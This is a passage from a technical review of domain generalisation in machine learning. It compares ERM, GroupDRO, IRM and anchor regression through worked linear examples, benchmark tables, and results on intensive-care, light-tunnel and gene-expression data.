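| MMD | 917 ± 0 | 1,579 ± 58 | 1.737 ± 0.010 |
| DANN | 1,029 ± 63 | 1,714 ± 78 | 1.770 ± 0.014 |
| IRM | 934 ± 20 | 1,782 ± 168 | 1.737 ± 0.016 |
| V-REx | 1,094 ± 99 | 1,628 ± 49 | 1.739 ± 0.003 |
| IB-IRM | 1,136 ± 99 | 1,531 ± 32 | 1.759 ± 0.003 |

Here IRM nearly matches GroupDRO on all three datasets, whereas it trails far behind on income and voting. CORAL has the lowest error on the simulated ship data and IB-IRM has the lowest on the real data, but neither beats ERM by more than the uncertainty. On temperature, the best and worst methods differ by less than 0.04 °C.

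IB-IRM has the lowest error on one ship dataset and the highest on the other. Its information bottleneck seems to cause the high error on the simulated data, because ERM with the bottleneck has an error of 1,105 kW there, while IRM without it has 934 kW. Kolesnikov also found that the methods with a bottleneck were more sensitive to their hyperparameters than the others.

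## When features that are not causes are worth keeping

Nastl and Hardt found that, on tabular data about people, models that use every feature can predict better in new domains than models restricted to likely causes. This doesn't contradict the causal guarantee, which is about the worst domain that could occur rather than the few in a benchmark.

### The worst-case guarantee

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state the guarantee for linear models as a minimax problem:

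b_causal = the b that minimises max over F of E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²]

Here X is the list of features, b is their weights, and E_F is the average over a distribution F. The maximum covers every distribution that interventions of any size on the features can produce while the equation for Y stays the same. For any other weights, the error has no upper limit, as in the toxin example.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) studies the case where hidden factors affect both the features and the label. The causal function still has the lowest worst-case error if all the interventions remove this confounding, or if, in a linear model, they make the features vary without limit in every direction. Otherwise another function may do better, but the strength of the confounding limits how far the best function can be from the causal one.

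The causal weights come with this guarantee, but they can have a much higher error than ordinary regression on the training distribution. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) adds that causal models often predict less well than other models when the changes in the test data are bounded.

### A worked example

The toxin example shows how large the change must be if we let the strength of the effect vary:

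- X₁ := noise with variance s
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance s
- X₂ := cY + noise with variance 1

There are two training domains, with s = 1 and s = 4, and c = 1 in both. The average of Y for a given X₁ is X₁ in every domain, so Ŷ = X₁ is the invariant predictor. In training, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ add up to 1, so we can write every rule of interest as Ŷ = (1 − w)X₁ + wX₂. Substituting the equations into Y − Ŷ cancels X₁ and leaves 1 − w times the noise in Y, minus w times the noise in X₂. The mean squared error in training is therefore

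(1 − w)²s + w²

The methods choose w as follows:

1. The invariant predictor has w = 0. Its errors are 1 and 4.
2. ERM minimises the sum of the two errors, 5(1 − w)² + 2w². Setting the derivative to zero gives 5(1 − w) = 2w, so w = 5/7, or about 0.71.
3. GroupDRO minimises the larger error, which is never below the other in the domain with s = 4. Minimising 4(1 − w)² + w² gives 4(1 − w) = w, so w = 0.8.

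If c changes in the test domain, X₁ no longer cancels, and the error becomes

w²(1 − c)²s + (1 − wc)²s + w²

GroupDRO's error at s = 1 is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 when c = 1, and 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.64 = 6.44 when c = −1. The table gives the errors at s = 1 for several values of c.

| c in the test domain | Invariant predictor | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| 1 (as in training) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
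| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 2.28 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 5.49 | 6.44 |

GroupDRO beats the invariant predictor when c² − 2.25c + 1 is negative, that is, for c between about 0.61 and 1.64. For ERM the range is 0.54 to 1.86. The effect can therefore lose more than a third of its strength before discarding it improves predictions. In a test domain with s = 4, where the cause alone predicts Y less well, GroupDRO's range widens to 0.32 to 1.93.

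GroupDRO is more fragile than ERM here, although it minimises the worst-case loss. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training domains, all of which have c = 1, so it does not extend to domains where c differs.

A method's average score on a benchmark depends on how often each value of c occurs. If c is either 1 or −1 and s = 1, the invariant predictor has a lower average squared error than GroupDRO once more than one test domain in 18 is reversed (c = −1). Reversed domains hurt GroupDRO's average less when the measure is accuracy, because all wrong predictions count equally, however large the error. If the task is to predict whether Y is above zero and all the noise is normal, the invariant predictor is right 75% of the time, while GroupDRO is right 82% of the time at c = 1 and 22% at c = −1. The invariant predictor then has the higher average accuracy only if more than about one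 domain in nine is reversed.

We can also ask which w is safest if c is certain to stay between 1 − d and 1 + d, for some d between 0 and 1. With s = 1, the answer is

w = (1 − d)/(1 + d² + (1 − d)²)

This gives w = 0.5 if c cannot change. If c can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, it gives w = 1/3, with a worst-case error of 0.83. It gives w = 0 only at d = 1, when the link between Y and X₂ can vanish.

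### Anchor regression: protection against bounded shifts

Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression for shifts of limited size. An *anchor* is a variable that causes differences in the data but that nothing else in the system affects, such as the domain an example comes from. With domains as anchors, the method solves

minimise over b: E[r²] + (γ − 1) Σₑ pₑ (average of r in domain e)²

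where r = Y − Xᵀb is the residual and pₑ is the share of examples from domain e. With γ = 1 this is ERM. A larger γ pushes the average residual in every domain towards zero. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches instrumental-variables regression, a method from economics that estimates a causal effect from variation with an outside source. The limit gives the causal weights if the domain affects Y only through the features.

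Anchor regression lies between the two families. Like the causally motivated methods, it penalises differences between domains, but only differences in average residuals, so its requirement is much weaker than IRM's. Like GroupDRO, it minimises the worst error over an explicit set of distributions. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the penalised error equals the largest error under shifts in the directions seen in training and up to √γ times as large. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) points out that this protection requires only training data.

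They illustrate the trade-off with a hidden factor H. The anchor A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and all the noise terms have variance 1:

- H := noise
- X := A + H + noise
- Y := X + 2H + noise

The causal weight on X is 1, but ERM sets it to 5/3 because X also carries information about H. For other values of γ, the weight is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). In the test domain, a constant t replaces A, and a rule with weight b has an error of (3 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + t²) + 1.

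| Rule | Weight on X | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Causal rule (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal rule beats ERM only when the shift is more than twice as large as in training. It beats anchor regression with γ = 5 only above t ≈ 3.5.

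If the model has no intercept, GroupDRO, V-REx and IRMv1 all return the ERM rule in this example. The two training domains are mirror images, so every weight has the same error in both, and the best multiplier, which IRMv1 checks, is also the same in both. Only the average residuals differ. They have opposite signs, and anchor regression penalises that difference. In the earlier example with X₁ and X₂, anchor regression is instead the method that returns the ERM rule, because all the averages are zero and γ has no effect.

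### Anchor regression in intensive care

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested anchor regression on 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They used linear models and a new version of the method for boosted trees. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead.

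They trained on five of six fairly similar databases and tested on the sixth. They also trained on all six and tested on three others that they had marked in advance as very different, including one from a children's hospital. For boosted trees predicting creatinine, a γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% on the children's hospital. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% on three databases.

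Londschien and colleagues judged whether such gains matter by counting how many patients from the target hospital a new model would need to match each anchor model. On several databases, the best γ roughly doubled that number. The gains were largest on the databases least like the training data, where a new model needed the fewest local patients to match the anchor model. This agrees with the theory, although one of its assumptions fails because the prediction task is noisier in some hospitals than in others.

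These figures assume a good γ, which is difficult to find. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation usually chose a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the other three. Knowing the likely shift isn't enough either, because in the linear models the best γ also fell about tenfold when ordinary regularisation increased tenfold.

### Effects that do not shift

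Anchor regression limits the size of the shift. Another approach is to ask which variables can shift at all. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies people who react to a model's predictions. Suppose an insurer sets premiums using a car's safety features and colour. A driver who adds safety features lowers both the premium and the risk of a claim, but one who chooses another colour may lower only the premium. Basing premiums only on features that affect the risk of a claim prevents this kind of manipulation.

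However, some effects of the label may be beyond anyone's control. Kühne and colleagues therefore recommend the *stable blanket*, which excludes the effects of the label that interventions can change directly, along with everything downstream of them, and keeps every other informative variable. They prove that, under any given intervention, no predictor that avoids the excluded variables has a lower error. This includes a predictor that uses only the causes. The stable blanket does not always have the lowest worst-case error, because an excluded variable can still carry usable information. It also requires knowing which variables can shift, or learning this from several domains.

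*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms, all with noise of variance 1. In the target domain, both causes and the first symptom shift by t, while the second symptom keeps its relation to the disease.

| Features used | Error in the target domain |
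|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Of the three feature sets, the one with all the features is best when the shift t is below about 1.2. Above that, the set that leaves out one of the two symptoms is best, though using all the features still beats using the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4.

The training domains may not show which symptom to leave out. If the domains differ only in the average of one cause, both symptoms look stable, and IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO all return the model with four features. Invariant causal prediction returns only the cause that varied. That feature is a true cause, but a model using it alone fails when the other cause shifts.

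### Traces of hidden causes

A feature can also be useful without being a cause or an effect of the label. In the example with the hidden factor H, suppose H itself increases by t in the test domain. X then rises by t and Y by 3t, so the causal rule is off by 2t on average and ERM by about 1.3t. If the data also include a variable Z, equal to H plus noise of variance 1, pooled regression gives Ŷ = 1.4X + 0.8Z. This rule is off by only 0.8t, although Z has no influence on Y. In a simulation with a shifted hidden factor, Rothenhäusler and colleagues also found that the causal rule had a higher error than ERM at every shift strength they plotted.

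*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) proposes that such shifts explain why ERM and models with all the features do so well on tabular data. In the paper's simulation, Y increases with X within every domain, but a hidden factor with a different average in each domain makes the pooled relation slope downwards. ERM learned the wrong direction, and IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each domain's X, such as its mean, recovered the right direction. Adding a variable that reflects the hidden factor improved the predictions further.

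The mechanism fits Nastl and Hardt's suggestion about why non-causal features helped, but the evidence that it explains the benchmark results is weak. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the domain adds about the label once the features are known, and interpreted the large values as a sign of hidden confounding. For seven of eight tabular tasks, the estimates are between 1.88 and 2.13. These estimates cannot be correct, because a yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit.

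Adding features did not always raise their accuracy in new domains. Going from the small causal set to the wider "arguably causal" set raised GroupDRO's accuracy from 69.6% to 73.5%, but using all the features lowered it to 72.3%. IRM's accuracy rose at both steps, from 61.2% to 63.0% and then to 64.9%. These figures are averages over five random hyperparameter settings, without tuning.

### Choosing with a few labelled target examples

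A hospital that adopts a model usually has data from some of its own patients, which makes the problem one of domain adaptation. Londschien and colleagues found that with very few local patients, it is best to use the external model unchanged. With more, it is best to refit that model on the local data, and with many, to train a new model on the local data alone.

Local labels can also show whether to trust a causal predictor. Kostin and colleagues study this for linear regression with n labelled target examples. They start from a list of feature sets that might be invariant, train one candidate model per set on the source data, and proceed as follows:

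1. Split the target examples into two halves and fit a model to the first half alone.
2. Reject every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. If none is left, return the target-only model.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, and reject those that differ too much from it.
4. Repeat step 3 until it rejects no more candidates.

Steps 1 and 2 ensure that the result is not much worse than ignoring the source data. The benefit of the candidates depends on their *margins*, the differences in target error between each candidate and the best one. If K candidates remain after step 2, the procedure can match the best of them when every margin is at least about

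log(K)/n

This also requires plenty of source data, a best candidate that is close to optimal in the target domain, and a minimum number of target examples that grows with the number of features. With K = 16 candidates and n = 100 target examples, log(K)/n is about 0.03, ignoring constant factors. The usual guarantee for picking the candidate with the lowest error on those examples is √(log(K)/n), or about 0.17.

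Kostin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for two candidates with a margin of Δ and unlimited source data. If n is below a constant times 1/Δ, any method that picks one of the two will, for some pair of source and target distributions, pick the worse one with at least a fixed probability. Even if a method may combine the candidates, its error will, for some pair of distributions, exceed the lowest possible error by at least Δ/8 with a fixed probability. The upper and lower bounds for two candidates therefore agree up to constants. Whether the factor log(K) is necessary for longer lists remains open.

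When the margin Δ between two candidates is too small to detect, the loss from picking the wrong one is only Δ. In the example with X₁ and X₂ at s = 1, the margin between ERM and the invariant predictor is 0.41 at c = 1, 0.08 at c = 0.6 and 4.49 at c = −1. As a rough guide, the number of labels needed to detect the margin grows with 1/Δ, which is about 2, 12 and 0.2 in these cases. A moderately weakened relation therefore takes more labels to detect than a reversed one, which needs only a few, but missing it matters less.

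### Experiments on physical and biological data

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on data from a *light tunnel*, a laboratory device in which light passes through two polarising filters and several sensors measure it. The device's causal structure is known. They predicted one sensor's reading, with three training domains of 10,000 examples each and a target domain in which an intervention caused a strong shift. The candidates were all the feature sets that passed the invariant causal prediction test.

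Pooled regression had the highest target error, followed by anchor regression and then the features common to all the accepted sets. The new procedure had a low error with few target labels. With more labels, it also did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error. Causal knowledge helps on this real dataset, but the device lets researchers intervene on single variables and know that they have done so.

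Kostin and colleagues did not have the causal knowledge for gene-expression data from human cells. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others, in domains where researchers had suppressed different genes. No feature set passed the invariance test, probably because many unmeasured genes affect the measured ones. So they had to use all 512 possible subsets of the nine genes as candidates.

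A third experiment compared causally motivated and non-causal training directly. The models predicted the brightness of the light source from camera images of the tunnel, using fixed CLIP features. The three training domains differed in camera settings. Kostin and colleagues trained a linear model with ERM, IRM and GroupDRO on every combination of these domains, which gave 21 candidates. The three models trained on all three domains were very similar, and all had a high target error. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to the training domains being too alike and the features being rich enough to fit them all at once. They ran IRM with a penalty weight of only 1, which may also have kept it close to ERM.

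With some labelled target images, the procedure's error moved from that of the best candidate towards that of a model trained only on those images. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on those images sometimes did worse than ignoring the source data.
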